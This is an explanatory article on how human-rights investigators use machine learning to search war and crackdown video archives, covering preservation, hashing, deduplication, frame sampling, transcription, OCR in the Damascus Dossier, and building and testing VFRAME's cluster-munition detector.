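# AI-assisted search of video archives for evidence of human-rights abuses

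## Why video archives are searched by machine

Human-rights groups, journalists and criminal investigators use machine learning to search video archives from wars and crackdowns for clips that may show human-rights abuses, because they hold far more footage than they have people to watch it. An archive here means a preserved collection of videos and images, with whatever its keepers know about the source of each file. After the software picks out clips, people have to work out what each one shows, whether it is genuine, and who was responsible for what happens in it.

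### The archives and the people who search them

The Syrian Archive is an example of how such collections grow. The Syrian journalist Hadi Al Khatib set it up in 2014, and Mnemonic, a non-profit organisation in Berlin that developed out of it, now runs it alongside archives for other countries. Every day its software copies newly posted footage from social media, and citizens and journalists send in a smaller amount directly, according to the British innovation foundation Nesta. The archive saves videos before anyone sorts or assesses them, because platforms delete violent footage under their own rules. In March 2021 Dia Kayyali of Mnemonic told the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw that almost a quarter of the collection was no longer available on YouTube.

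VFRAME, a project that builds image-recognition software for the archive, counted over 3,314,000 videos there in its *Scene Summarization* (2021). It put a typical video at about two and a half minutes, or 4,500 frames (still pictures). That comes to some 15 billion frames, which would take nearly 16 years to play without a break. The Economist's *AI helps scour video archives for evidence of human-rights abuses* said in June 2021 that the Syrian collection would take 40 years to play, until 2061. Both estimates may be sound, since a minority of long recordings could raise the average to about six minutes while the typical clip stays short.

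Newer totals are larger but cover different kinds of material. Mnemonic's entry in an aid-transparency registry, IATI (2026), lists over 30 million digital records from Syria, Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Iran, equivalent to more than 100 years of video. Not all records are videos, however. The Syrian Archive had by then passed 5.2 million items, which include texts, articles, images and maps, according to Syria Direct's *Syria online*. Mnemonic's Ukrainian Archive accounts for over 7.6 million of the records, according to LawPod's *Nataliia Gladkova On The Ukrainian Archive*. The War Archive, a separate Ukrainian project founded in March 2022 by the non-governmental organisation Docudays UA and the company Infoscope, holds about 37 million media files, the website Ukrainian Photographers reports.

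The United Nations keeps its own collections. In December 2016 the General Assembly created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism for Syria to collect, preserve and analyse evidence and prepare files for criminal proceedings (IIIM, 2026). It had supported 257 investigations by December 2025, according to IIIM's *Bulletin N° 14* (2025). A similar UN body, the Myanmar Mechanism, has collected more than 28 million items from over 1,600 sources, according to its 2026 annual report. It shares material with the International Criminal Court and with authorities in Argentina (Myanmar Mechanism, 2026). Some of the footage the UN holds never appeared online. UNITAD, the UN team that investigated Islamic State in Iraq, took some of its video from the phones and computers of captured or dead fighters.

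Most of the people who search this material work in small teams. Human Rights Watch's eight-person digital investigations team used AI in 2026 to help analyse nearly 40,000 posts for a report on killings of civilians in Burkina Faso, according to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026). Newsrooms do similar work. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) has described a project in which journalists wrote software to find the white evidence labels in a large set of images and read the text on them.

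### What watching costs

A person watching footage for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, would get through 1,840 hours a year. At that pace, VFRAME's 16 years of Syrian video would take about 75 working years to play once, and the 100 years of video that Mnemonic now reports would take more than 470. Checking the footage would take additional time. Human Rights Watch's team spent a week on a single attack, on a primary school in southern Iran, checking scores of videos and photographs against satellite images.

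Jay Aronson, who directs the Center for Human Rights Science at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Computer Vision and Machine Learning for Human Rights Video Analysis* (2018) that manual analysis becomes prohibitively expensive once an organisation has to pay for it, and that volunteers often lack the necessary languages or local knowledge. As a result, investigators leave large parts of a collection unwatched. This matters most for abuses spread thinly over many towns and years, which may amount to a systematic violation even though no single video shows one.

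VFRAME's object detector, a model trained to mark where a given kind of object appears in an image, handled about 30 frames a second. That is roughly the speed at which video plays, so a single processing thread would have needed almost 16 years to examine every frame, about as long as a person would need to watch the footage. VFRAME cut this to about eight days on one workstation by examining only a small selection of frames from each video and skipping some videos altogether. Machine processing also compares well with human viewing on cost. In 2017 Carnegie Mellon researchers put the computing cost of processing 800 hours of video at about $1,872, or $2.34 per hour.

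Watching also harms the people who do it. Secondary trauma is a stress reaction to the graphic details of someone else's suffering. *Safer Viewing* (Baker, Stover and colleagues, 2020) cites an online survey of human-rights workers in which 19.4% met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder and another 18.8% came close. It also cites an interview study in which 44% of human-rights and humanitarian workers reported high or very high personal effects such as flashbacks, nightmares and isolation. Neither study isolates the effect of video, since people in this field may also encounter violence and its victims in person. A later review, *Vicarious Trauma via the Observation of Extremist Atrocities* (2025), assessed 34 articles on occupations from drone warfare to digital forensics and links exposure to traumatic images and events with burnout and the wish to quit. Karim Khan, then head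 of UNITAD, told The Economist that secondary trauma kept his staff turnover high.

Reviewers, the people who watch what the software flags and decide what it shows, can only partly protect themselves from distressing footage. Baker and colleagues surveyed 33 student investigators, of whom 30 limited the sound and 29 limited their exposure to graphic images, for instance by shrinking the picture. Some could not always do so, because the sound may explain the scene and a landmark may be legible only at full size. Software can help by showing a reviewer a few still frames before the video plays, as VFRAME's summaries do. It can also make the working day worse, because a good search removes the hours in which nothing happens and leaves reviewers with the worst of the footage. When Carnegie Mellon's researchers trained a model to find corpses, 95 of its top 100 results were correct, and whoever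 checked the list had to look at them.

### From a hit to a piece of evidence

Suppose that software scans an archive for a type of cluster bomb and flags a clip of a street with a metal cylinder lying in it. This clip is a hit, meaning a video or moment that the software reports as possibly relevant but that no person has checked yet. A hit shows only that some frames resemble what the software learned to look for. The resemblance can be slight; an early Carnegie Mellon model for mortar launchers also picked out power lines.

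A reviewer then watches the clip and decides that the cylinder is a bomb casing and not a drainpipe, which makes the clip a checked hit. The clip could still be fake, or come from another town or another war. Verification establishes whether it is genuine and where and when someone filmed it. Attribution, which links the act to a person, unit or state, usually needs facts from outside the clip, such as which forces own this type of bomb and which aircraft were flying that day. For a court, investigators must add a chain of custody, the record of who held the file, when, and what they did to it. The prosecution also has a duty of disclosure, which requires it to give the defence the material it holds, including anything that may help the accused.

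Software is used mostly at the start of this sequence. Aronson found the Carnegie Mellon system most useful for filtering irrelevant videos out of an analyst's queue, and judged it too unreliable to label a collection without substantial human checking. Models have improved greatly since, but a hit still doesn't show who held the file or who gave an order. Programs can also help later, for instance by synchronising several recordings of one event. In Legal Examiner's *War Crimes Investigations Aided by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law professor Yvonne McDermott Rees said of a project on footage from Yemen that "the aim here is not to replace human investigators".

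Few archived videos get as far as verification. In 2021 the Syrian Archive had saved more than 3.5 million videos and authenticated just over 8,000, or about one in 440, according to *Hadi Al Khatib*, TIME's profile of its founder. Yet Syrian Future Movement's *International Archives Day*, published in June 2026, credits the archive with having "collected, preserved, and verified" more than 3,578,591 records, which does not distinguish saving a file from verifying it. The same confusion can do serious harm with a single clip. If a program labels a video "soldier shoots civilian" and a later reader of the database mistakes the label for a reviewer's finding, the man in uniform is accused only because the footage resembles a shooting.

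### Evidence of a crime and evidence of who committed it

Footage of a bombed clinic may prove that an attack took place without revealing anything about the pilot or the commander. International prosecutors distinguish between crime-base evidence, which proves that a crime occurred, and linkage evidence, which connects an accused person to it. The Myanmar Mechanism examines its material for both, checking whether an item helps to prove the elements of a crime and whether it ties individuals to that crime as direct perpetrators or through command responsibility. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish.

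Crime-base evidence and linkage evidence seldom appear in the same shot. Aronson quotes the architect Eyal Weizman, who observed that for every video showing both a shooter and a victim, many more show only one of them, or only the moments before or after. A search for explosions and bodies will mostly return crime-base evidence, while the linkage evidence may be in a dull recording of a convoy, a parade or an officer's speech. Sam Dubberley, who directs Human Rights Watch's technology, rights and investigations division, told The Independent that people post videos "you think they never would", often in small groups on the messaging service Telegram that they believe are private.

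### Measuring a search: an example with 100 videos

In a hypothetical archive of 100 videos, 10 show a cluster bomb, so the base rate (the share of relevant videos) is 10%. The software gives each video a score between 0 and 1 and reports a hit when the score is above a threshold chosen by the user. At a threshold of 0.5, it reports 12 hits, 8 of which show the bomb.

Precision is the share of hits that are relevant, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of all relevant videos that the search finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant videos that the software flags, here 4 out of 90, or about 4%. Moving the threshold changes all three measures.

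| Threshold | Hits | Correct hits | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 100% | 22% |

A journalist who needs one clear example by the evening may prefer the top row, but an investigator who must not miss a victim would choose the bottom row and accept 20 wasted viewings.

Precision also depends on how common relevant videos are in the archive. Suppose that only 1 of the 100 videos shows the bomb, and that at a threshold of 0.5 the software finds it but also flags 4 irrelevant ones. Precision drops to 1 in 5 although the software is the same. Relevant videos can be far rarer in real archives. VFRAME's 2022 pilot found over 1,000 videos of one cluster bomb, the RBK-250, in a collection of over 3 million, according to Ars Electronica's *Who Owns the Truth*. That is about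 1 in 3,000, so false alarms will outnumber correct hits even if the software wrongly flags only a very small share of the irrelevant videos. Recall was easy to calculate in the example because someone had watched all 100 videos, but nobody can do that with a real archive.

### From single detectors to general models

In the mid-2010s, Carnegie Mellon researchers tried their system, E-LAMP, on about 500 videos from Aleppo. It had over 2,500 ready-made concepts but none for a mortar launcher, so an operator had to pick example clips and correct the results until the model improved. VFRAME's founder, Adam Harvey, began working with the Syrian Archive's researchers in 2017, and the project went on to train detectors for particular munitions. In 2021, UNITAD started using Zeteo, a search tool that could look for explosions, beheadings or a known person's face. Human Rights First (2022) announced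 SurvAI, a tool for detecting and categorising violence in video. Newer systems are more general. Many use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a clip, an image or a phrase. Similar things have similar numbers, so a user can type a description and retrieve matching footage. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Visual Index* describes one such tool, which makes thousands of hours of footage searchable by what appears or what people say on screen. *WISE* (2026) presents another, a general search engine for images, sound, faces and speech that journalists already use on material from social media. With these tools, an investigator can often try a new question by typing a sentence, without first finding examples and training a model as E-LAMP's operators had to.

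## Preparing an archive for search

A search with a trained detector or a typed description covers only the footage that the archive managed to save. It usually covers less, because the software works on a few still frames, a transcript or a numerical fingerprint rather than the whole recording. Later searches can't find anything lost during this preparation, however good the model is.

### Saving the file before it disappears

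Archives of recent wars get most of their material from platforms they do not control. In 2017, 95% of the videos in the database of the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, a non-profit organisation that documents the Syrian war, came from YouTube, according to Texas Public Radio's *YouTube Inadvertently Erases Syrian War Videos In Purge Of Extremist Propaganda* (2017). That year YouTube started using machine learning to find extremist material, and it also removed genuine documentation of the war. By 2021 the Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, which Rudaw described as only a fraction of those deleted. The archive measures losses by comparing the copies on its own servers with those still online, so its figures leave out every video that disappeared before the archive could copy it.

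Political pressure, like automatic filters, can lead platforms to remove evidence. In October 2025 YouTube closed the channels of three Palestinian human-rights groups, removing more than 700 videos, according to The Intercept's *YouTube Quietly Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations*. The videos included testimony from Palestinians about torture by Israeli forces. The Express Tribune (2025) linked the closures to US sanctions. Some of the videos survive on Facebook, Vimeo or the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, but these copies may be more heavily compressed and lack the original upload date and comments.

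OHCHR, the UN human rights office, warns that graphic footage may be the most valuable as proof but is also among the most likely to disappear. Its *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* advises investigators to collect the most reliable version they know of immediately if removal looks likely, and to look for better versions afterwards. Delay also distorts search results. If a platform deletes footage of killings faster than footage of marches, an archive that starts copying late will hold too little footage of killings, and a search that finds few may reflect the platform's rules more than what happened.

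### Computing a hash

The next step is to compute a hash of the saved file, which is a short string of characters calculated from every byte in it. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. For the word "hello" they begin with 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" with a capital letter they begin with 185f8db3. If someone alters one pixel of a saved video or cuts one second from it, the hash changes just as completely. An archivist who records the hash on the day of collection can compute it again five years later to check whether the file has changed. A mismatch does not show where or how the file changed, or who changed it.

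The same check catches accidental damage. In *Digital Evidence Preservation*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) estimate that an archivist can be very confident that unpowered magnetic tape will stay readable for 20 years, a hard disk for under two years and a solid-state drive for under one year, although most media last longer. The Berkeley Protocol recommends keeping at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. If one copy decays, its hash no longer matches, and the archivist can replace it from a copy whose hash does.

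A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. It does not show that the video is genuine, since a staged video has a valid hash too. An archive that hashes its files two years after collecting them cannot rule out changes made in those two years. The list of hashes also needs protection, because someone who can edit both the videos and the list can alter a video and replace its hash to match.

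Search software often needs every video in the same format, but converting the files and discarding the old versions can destroy every original in the collection. OHCHR therefore tells investigators to keep an untouched evidentiary copy and do all analysis on working copies, in a separate storage system if possible. It also tells them to record every change.

### Keeping the source data

A video file rarely contains enough information to show where it came from. For material from the web, the Berkeley Protocol treats the page's address, its source code and a dated capture of the full page as the minimum for evidence in court. It also recommends saving the uploader's identifier, the upload time, any location tag and relevant comments. The collector's name and the time of collection, taken from an accurate clock, should be recorded too.

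The details on a video's original web page matter most when nobody can find the person who filmed it. The upload time sets a latest possible date for the event, which can expose an old clip that someone later passes off as new. A comment may name the street. If an archive keeps only the video and the platform then deletes the page, a reviewer who finds a killing in the video has no uploader to contact and no date to start from. The file's hash may still match, which shows that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but the reviewer can establish little else about it.

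### Finding duplicates without throwing evidence away

People repost dramatic footage, so an archive may hold dozens of versions of one recording. Reviewers waste time on the repeats and watch the same death repeatedly. Analysts who count search results may also mistake twelve copies of one air strike video for footage of twelve strikes.

A hash finds only copies that are identical byte for byte. Platforms recompress videos on upload, and users trim them, add logos or film them off another screen. Each of these changes produces a completely different hash, which is also why hashes are good at exposing tampering.

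A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it records the rough appearance of a picture. In one simple version, the software shrinks a frame to a grid of 9 by 8 grey squares and notes, for each pair of adjacent squares in each row, whether the left one is brighter, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. Recompression might change three of them, while two unrelated frames would typically differ in about half. But cropping or rotating the picture shifts the whole grid and can make a copy look unrelated. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) notes that watermarks, slight rotations and blurs can all make automated analysis fail.

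Embeddings handle such changes better, since they represent a frame's content rather than the brightness of its squares. But they also introduce a new kind of error, because different recordings of similar streets can have similar embeddings. Finding clipped copies requires comparing frames or scenes, because a single embedding for a ten-minute compilation may be very different from the embedding of a 20-second clip inside it. Software from Benetech, a non-profit technology organisation, samples frames at regular intervals and can also detect scenes. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, it fingerprints each scene as well as the sampled frames.

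The user still has to decide how similar two videos must be to count as a match. Bayanat's *Video Deduplication* describes how this human-rights documentation database imports Benetech's results, which give each pair of videos a distance between 0 and 0.7. Bayanat labels a pair "potentially duplicate" below 0.3 and "potentially related" between 0.3 and 0.5, cut-offs based on testing by the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre. It links the two records and deletes neither, so a wrong match takes a reviewer a minute to check and no evidence is lost.

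Deleting matches would be dangerous even if every match were correct, because "similar" videos can be related in several ways. *FIVR* (2018) separates duplicate-scene videos, which share footage from the same camera, from complementary-scene videos, which show the same moment from different viewpoints, and incident-scene videos, which need only show the same incident. Researchers use these labels to test retrieval software on 225,960 videos from 4,687 events. *DnS* (2021) explains that one of the tests counts all three relationships as correct matches, so software tuned for that test would be poor at removing only duplicates. If two people film a shooting from opposite pavements, their videos provide independent evidence of it, and an investigator who keeps only the better picture loses the corroboration.

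Even among true copies, the best-looking one may not be the most useful. Eron, Edwards and Issacharoff (2026), in *Symposium on Visual Investigations*, describe how the analysis platform VSIN sorted the Bangladesh Protest Archive, a collection of more than 10,000 images and videos of the 2024 uprising. VSIN groups the versions of a video and marks one as the "original" by its duration and quality, and researchers then confirm the result. This is usually sensible, but the longest or sharpest version can lack important evidence. Suppose an eyewitness posts a shaky 40-second video, and a television channel later posts the last 25 seconds of it, sharpened and with a logo. A third account then puts the channel's version into a two-minute compilation. The compilation is the longest and may be the sharpest, but only the eyewitness's copy has the first 15 seconds, in which an officer raises a rifle,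 and only its page leads to the person who was there. An archive can save reviewers' time by showing them one version per group, provided that it keeps all the versions and searches all the footage they contain.

Filters that run alongside can do similar damage. Benetech's tool can exclude dark videos and those below a minimum length. This removes a good deal of useless material, but it would also remove footage of a night raid or a four-second recording of a gunshot.

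### Choosing frames

Once an archive has grouped its duplicates, it must decide how much of each video the software will examine. The Syrian Archive's videos, at about 4,500 frames each, come to 14.9 billion frames. A detector that handled 43 frames a second on one workstation, somewhat faster than VFRAME's, would need 347 million seconds, or about 11 years, to examine them all once. The time falls in proportion to the number of frames:

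| Frames per video | Total frames | Time at 43 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,500 | 14.9 billion | 11 years |
| 150 (one per second) | 497 million | 134 days |
| About 38 (one every four seconds) | 124 million | 33 days |
| 12 (a short summary) | 40 million | 11 days |

Sampling fewer frames lowers recall. Suppose that a camera swings past a bomb casing and shows it for half a second, or about 15 frames. Software that examines every frame has 15 chances to find it. Sampling one frame per second catches the casing only half the time, and sampling one every four seconds catches it only one time in eight. If no sampled frame shows the casing, no detector can find it. Even a frame that does show it may be blurred because the camera was moving.

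Sampling at fixed intervals also produces redundant frames, such as 60 nearly identical pictures of a man talking to the camera for a minute. Scene summarisation tries to take frames where the picture changes. VFRAME's method first shrinks each frame to about 160 pixels across and masks the borders, where logos tend to appear. It then reduces the picture to its outlines and drops frames with too few outlines, such as a shot of blank sky. For each remaining frame it computes a perceptual hash and an embedding, and it starts a new scene when consecutive frames differ by more than a set amount. After removing repeated scenes and limiting the total to around 50 frames, the software finds a steady moment in each scene and takes the sharpest picture there. Finally, it groups similar images and picks 12 to 15 representatives.

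In VFRAME's example, a video of just over five minutes is reduced from 9,200 frames to 12. For detection, the project uses a larger set of roughly 10 to 100 frames per video, which takes one to three seconds to process. Videos with a match can then be analyzed in full, frame by frame.

That second pass cannot find a video if none of its selected frames show the object. Summarisation works well for places and crowds, which fill the picture, but less reliably for small objects. A fragment 20 pixels wide in a frame of 1,280 pixels is under three pixels wide once the software has shrunk the frame to 160, so its appearance hardly registers as a change of scene. Skipping unsteady moments removes blur, but people who film under fire move the camera constantly. *Scene Detection Policies and Keyframe Extraction Strategies for Large-Scale Video Analysis* (2025) uses a simpler method, picking the frame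 in each scene with the highest weighted score for contrast and brightness. This gives attractive previews, but the brightest frame of a night attack may be the flash that hides everything else.

A compressed video file stores complete pictures at intervals and only the changes in the frames between them. Using just the complete pictures is a shortcut that takes little computing. The GDELT Project, which analyses television news, tried this on a Russian broadcast and reported in *Experiments With FFMPEG Scene Detection* that compression damage made some pictures unintelligible and that whole sequences were missing.

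How densely to sample frames from a video depends on the target. One frame every few seconds may be enough to find a burning building, but a search for small munitions or a badge needs far more. An archive can process everything once at low density and later sample footage from the places and dates that matter more densely, as long as it has kept the full files and a record of which frames the software examined.

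### Transcribing speech

A video's soundtrack often contains information that the picture lacks. The person filming may say the date and the name of the village, or a commander may shout an order off camera. Speech recognition turns speech into time-coded text, so a search for a place name can find the moment someone says it.

Speech recognition works better in some languages than in others, and regional dialects, gunfire and several people shouting make it harder. The GDELT Project's *Using Gemini To Flag Corrupted News Broadcast Videos Through Visual Analysis* mentions broadcasts that cannot be fully transcribed because the speech model supports their language poorly. Eron and colleagues regard transcription errors as relatively easy to spot and correct, compared with wrong identifications or locations, but a reviewer has to be listening to the clip to catch them. If the software misspells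 a village's name, a search for that name will miss the clip, and the reviewer may never hear it. Searching for likely misspellings helps, as does keeping the audio to transcribe again with a better model. A blank transcript should include a note saying whether the clip is silent or recognition failed.

### Reading text in images: the Damascus Dossier

Text in the picture can be just as valuable, because street signs, number plates and document headings directly identify places, vehicles and documents. Optical character recognition (OCR) makes this text searchable. The Damascus Dossier, an investigation published in December 2025, shows how much careful preparation this takes.

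The former head of the military police's Evidence Preservation Unit in Damascus secured a hard drive of photographs during the fall of Bashar al-Assad, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The German broadcaster NDR obtained the photographs and shared them with ICIJ. Most date from 2015 to 2024 and show prisoners who had died in custody. The Data and Research Center, a company that builds tools for investigators, had to extract information from roughly 100,000 images, many of them duplicates, without anyone viewing each one. The company's account appears in GIJN's *The Damascus Dossier*.

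The developers gave every image a record in a small database that tracked its progress through each stage. If the process crashed, it could resume where it had stopped, and the developers could repeat the text recognition with new settings without starting again.

The software first read the metadata that digital cameras write into each photograph in a format called EXIF, such as the time, the camera model and the serial number. Many of these fields were empty, and a camera's clock is right only if someone sets it. The folder names were just as useful. They mixed Arabic and Latin characters and contained dates in several styles, so the software searched every level of the folder path for anything like a date. Where it found only a day and a month, it took the year from a folder higher up. The team could then compare the folder dates with those in the metadata.

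The developers next had to find the labels, white rectangles that officials had pasted onto most pictures, with dark text giving the victim's number and the responsible police or military unit. They used a flood fill, which works like the paint bucket in a drawing program, because running OCR on the whole photograph would have been slow and error-prone. The fill starts from a white pixel and spreads to every adjoining white pixel until it meets another color. If the white area ends in straight edges, it is probably a label. The software at first missed labels crowded with text, so the team added checks that a box had a minimum size and was at least 60% white. To save time, the software looked for rectangles in a shrunken copy of each photograph and then cropped the label from the full-size image.

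To read the labels, the team first tried the open-source program Tesseract, which was unreliable with Arabic, especially underlined words. It then switched to the text recognition built into Apple's operating system, running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. Early results were poor because the software, by default, chooses between doubtful characters by favoring real words. That helps with a newspaper, but a prisoner's number is an arbitrary sequence, and "correcting" it toward a familiar word produces a different number. Even one wrong character could attach one man's death to another man's name. The developers switched off language correction and restricted the output to the Arabic alphabet and the few other characters they knew occurred on the labels. Accuracy then improved greatly.

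The finished database took up only a few megabytes. Investigators used a web page that showed each cropped label beside the recognised text, which they could correct. Where the software had found no label, the page blurred the photograph, leaving just enough detail for a reviewer to confirm that it contained no white rectangle. The full picture appeared only if the reviewer clicked a button.

People still had to look at the photographs. According to ICIJ's *Inside the Damascus Dossier*, its data team counted more than 10,200 bodies in 33,000 photographs by working through the detainee numbers in the folder names by hand. After seeing thousands of images, one team member could not bear to look at any more. The journalists compiled 323 names from text in the photographs, which Arabic speakers helped to check. This gave names for only about 3% of the dead, mainly because the labels usually had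 just numbers.

Twelve journalists examined a random sample of 540 photographs to describe the condition of the bodies, and a second journalist reviewed each photograph. Nearly three-quarters of the photographs showed signs of starvation. The margin of error for the share of photographs is about five percentage points at ICIJ's chosen 98% confidence level. The share of people could differ somewhat, because there are about three photographs per body and some victims may appear more often than others.

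Much of this carries over to video. OCR without language correction, cropped views for reviewers and a database that records each file's progress would all suit a search for number plates. Language correction may help with street names, so it is worth leaving on for those. The flood fill would work badly on video because it depends on flat white rectangles, whereas a road sign in a video is tilted, shaded and blurred by movement. However, the same sign may appear in 30 frames, and software can compare the readings and flag characters that differ. Footage from social media has no equivalent of folder names, so researchers have to rely on the saved web page instead.

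### Cloud models and local ones

The Damascus team ruled out cloud services from the start. The developers kept all images and results on computers they fully controlled, although they had to learn Apple's programming language to use the Mac's software. The photographs showed the naked and mutilated bodies of prisoners, many of whose relatives did not yet know they were dead. If the team had sent the pictures to an outside company, the pictures' safety would have depended on that company's staff, security and legal obligations.

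Other projects divide the work among several models. VSIN sends material to Google's Gemini models for descriptions and likely locations, and uses open-source models to find duplicates, objects, faces and voices. Valdes Ramirez explains in *Enhancing Video Content Metadata Using AI-Generated Summaries* that the World Bank's archives run the speech model Whisper on the bank's own premises because the recordings are sensitive, and pair it with a private instance of ChatGPT-4o.

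Price is no longer a strong reason to avoid cloud models. GDELT paid between $0.0008 and $0.0020 per request to have Gemini 3.8 Flash examine a news broadcast as a grid of small pictures, one for every four seconds. At $0.0012, one such question about each of the Syrian Archive's 3,314,000 videos would cost about $4,000. That estimate is somewhat low for evidence searches, because GDELT asked only whether a recording was corrupted or showed a static screen, and the tiny pictures that suffice for this would not show a cartridge case. Still, a group with no graphics hardware and no engineer can get capable analysis for the price of a workstation.

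Cloud providers filter content, and their filters could constantly reject footage from an archive of killings. The World Bank's system rewrites text and tries again after a filter rejects it. Unless the software logs each rejection, a rejected video will look the same as a video with nothing relevant in it. Providers also replace their models, which makes old results hard to reproduce, whereas an archive can keep a local model unchanged.

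These drawbacks may be acceptable for footage that is already public, although an investigator's questions about it can still reveal the target of an inquiry. Leaked material and videos from people who could face reprisals belong on local machines, even if the local model is weaker and reviewers have to check more of its output. Benetech's software makes fingerprints of 300 to 500 characters, which nobody can use to rebuild the original video, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. Two archives that keep their footage local could therefore compare fingerprints to find the recordings they have in common without exchanging footage, though each would learn that the other holds them.

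## Searching for a known weapon or object

An investigator who knows which weapon to look for can train an object detector on images of that weapon and run it on frames sampled from an archive's videos. The method suits factory-made objects with a distinctive shape, such as a bomb casing or a grenade. For rare weapons, developers have to make most of the training images themselves.

### How an object detector works

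To train a detector, a person first draws a rectangle around every example of the object in a set of pictures and labels it with the object's name. The detector, a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, predicts its own boxes for the same pictures, and a training program measures the error. In YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, the error has three parts: how badly the box is placed, whether the detector was right that an object was there, and whether it named the object correctly. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error and repeats this over the whole set, often dozens of times. Pictures without the weapon are also useful because they teach the detector not to mistake similar objects, such as drainpipes, for the weapon.

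After training, the detector produces a list of boxes for each new frame and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software removes duplicate boxes around the same object, drops every box that scores below the threshold, and reports the rest as hits. The score is useful for ranking hits, but a database entry reading "cluster munition, 0.9" doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the video shows a cluster munition. Boxes that score 0.9 may nearly all be right in a test set where bombs are common but mostly wrong in an archive where they are rare.

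Developers test a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew. A detector's box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels square and the detector's is 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, a ratio of 0.67, so the detection is correct. At 40 pixels too far, the ratio is 0.43, and the result counts as both a false alarm and a miss. An archive search can tolerate less precise boxes, since a box in roughly the right place still takes the reviewer to the right moment.

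### Too few photographs

Pictures of a rare munition are difficult to find but cheap to label. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) puts the price at about $0.30 per bounding box, so labeling 100 pictures with three boxes each would cost $108, including quality checks.

The 9N235 and the 9N210 are nearly identical submunitions, small explosive charges that a rocket carries and scatters over an area. They have appeared in a great deal of footage from Ukraine. Yet Harvey and LeBrun reported in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* that in 2023 there were still only hundreds of photographs of them online, many of them duplicates. Emile LeBrun works at Tech 4 Tracing, a non-profit that applies new technology to arms control.

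Developers have to divide such a collection into separate sets for training the detector, choosing its settings and testing it. If 300 photographs remained after removing duplicates, a developer might train on 210 and test on 45, and each missed munition would then lower the measured recall by more than two percentage points. Even fewer photographs are available of some weapons. OSMP, an online catalogue of munitions photographed in conflicts, has only two entries for one Russian air-dropped cluster bomb.

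VFRAME responded by making the training pictures on a computer. Its first prototype was for another cluster submunition, the AO-2.5RT, according to Ars Electronica. Each detector covers very little, which Harvey considers necessary. In The New Institute's *From Syria to Ukraine*, he said he had learned from Syria that "AI needs to be hyperfocused in order to be effective", which means studying in detail how people use and film a particular munition.

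### Building the 9N235/9N210 detector

In early spring 2022, staff of VFRAME and Tech 4 Tracing began the work by travelling to a military bomb-disposal centre in Europe that had a real submunition with its explosive removed. It had to be undamaged, because any dent would appear in the computer model. They put it on an automatic turntable and took about 200 high-resolution photographs from different angles. Photogrammetry software, which works out an object's shape by matching points across photographs, turned these into a 3D model accurate to less than a millimetre.

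The team then placed the model in computer-made scenes and rendered more than 10,000 training images. Their software, based on the 3D program Blender, varied the light, the lens, the ground, the dirt and the damage. A 9N235 often sticks in soft earth with its six black tail fins pointing up, and sometimes the fins break off, so the scenes showed both cases. Because the software had placed the submunition, it could also draw the box around it, so nobody had to label the images by hand. People reviewed every image and removed unrealistic ones.

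Detectors can pick up differences between rendered images and photographs. The team therefore 3D-printed life-size plastic replicas, painted and muddied them, and photographed them outdoors. This gave the detector examples taken with a real lens in real light, without any risk from explosives. Harvey and LeBrun warned that developers who test a detector only on rendered images will get overconfident and misleading results, because the test images have the same textures as the training images.

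They built the benchmark, the collection of pictures for the final test, from photographs and video frames. It contained 2,099 annotations, each marking one submunition:

| Source of the picture | Annotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas and real submunitions together | 722 | 34.4% |
| Replicas only | 606 | 28.9% |
| Real submunitions without explosive | 727 | 34.6% |
| Social media | 44 | 2.1% |

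### What the test results mean

The detector found 2,076 of the 2,099 submunitions, a recall of 98.9%. It also drew 63 boxes where there was no submunition, for a precision of 97.1%. Harvey and LeBrun reported only an F1 score, which was 0.98 at a threshold of 0.641. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The counts above give the same score.

These are excellent results for a detector trained with almost no pictures from the web. They are much weaker evidence of how well it would search an archive, where nearly all the footage resembles the 44 social-media examples. If the detector had missed all 44 and found everything else, its recall would still have been 97.9%. If all 23 actual misses were among those 44, its recall on social media would be 48%. That is unlikely, and the article shows correct detections on compressed social-media pictures, including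 one of a submunition partly hidden inside its rocket. But even if the detector found all 44, the sample would be too small to rule out a true recall of about 93%.

The other 98% of the benchmark is probably easier, since it comes mainly from people who set out to photograph a submunition, while someone filming the aftermath of an attack may catch one for half a second at the edge of the frame. Replicas may also be easier to find than real munitions, and pictures with replicas supplied 63% of VFRAME's annotations. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that when researchers at Binghamton University tested a detector for the PFM-1, a small scatterable landmine, it scored 75% to 80% on precision and recall for printed replicas and only 60% to 70% for real inert mines. The researchers suspected that the difference came from the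 paint, or from a letter cut into the inert mines to mark them as training devices.

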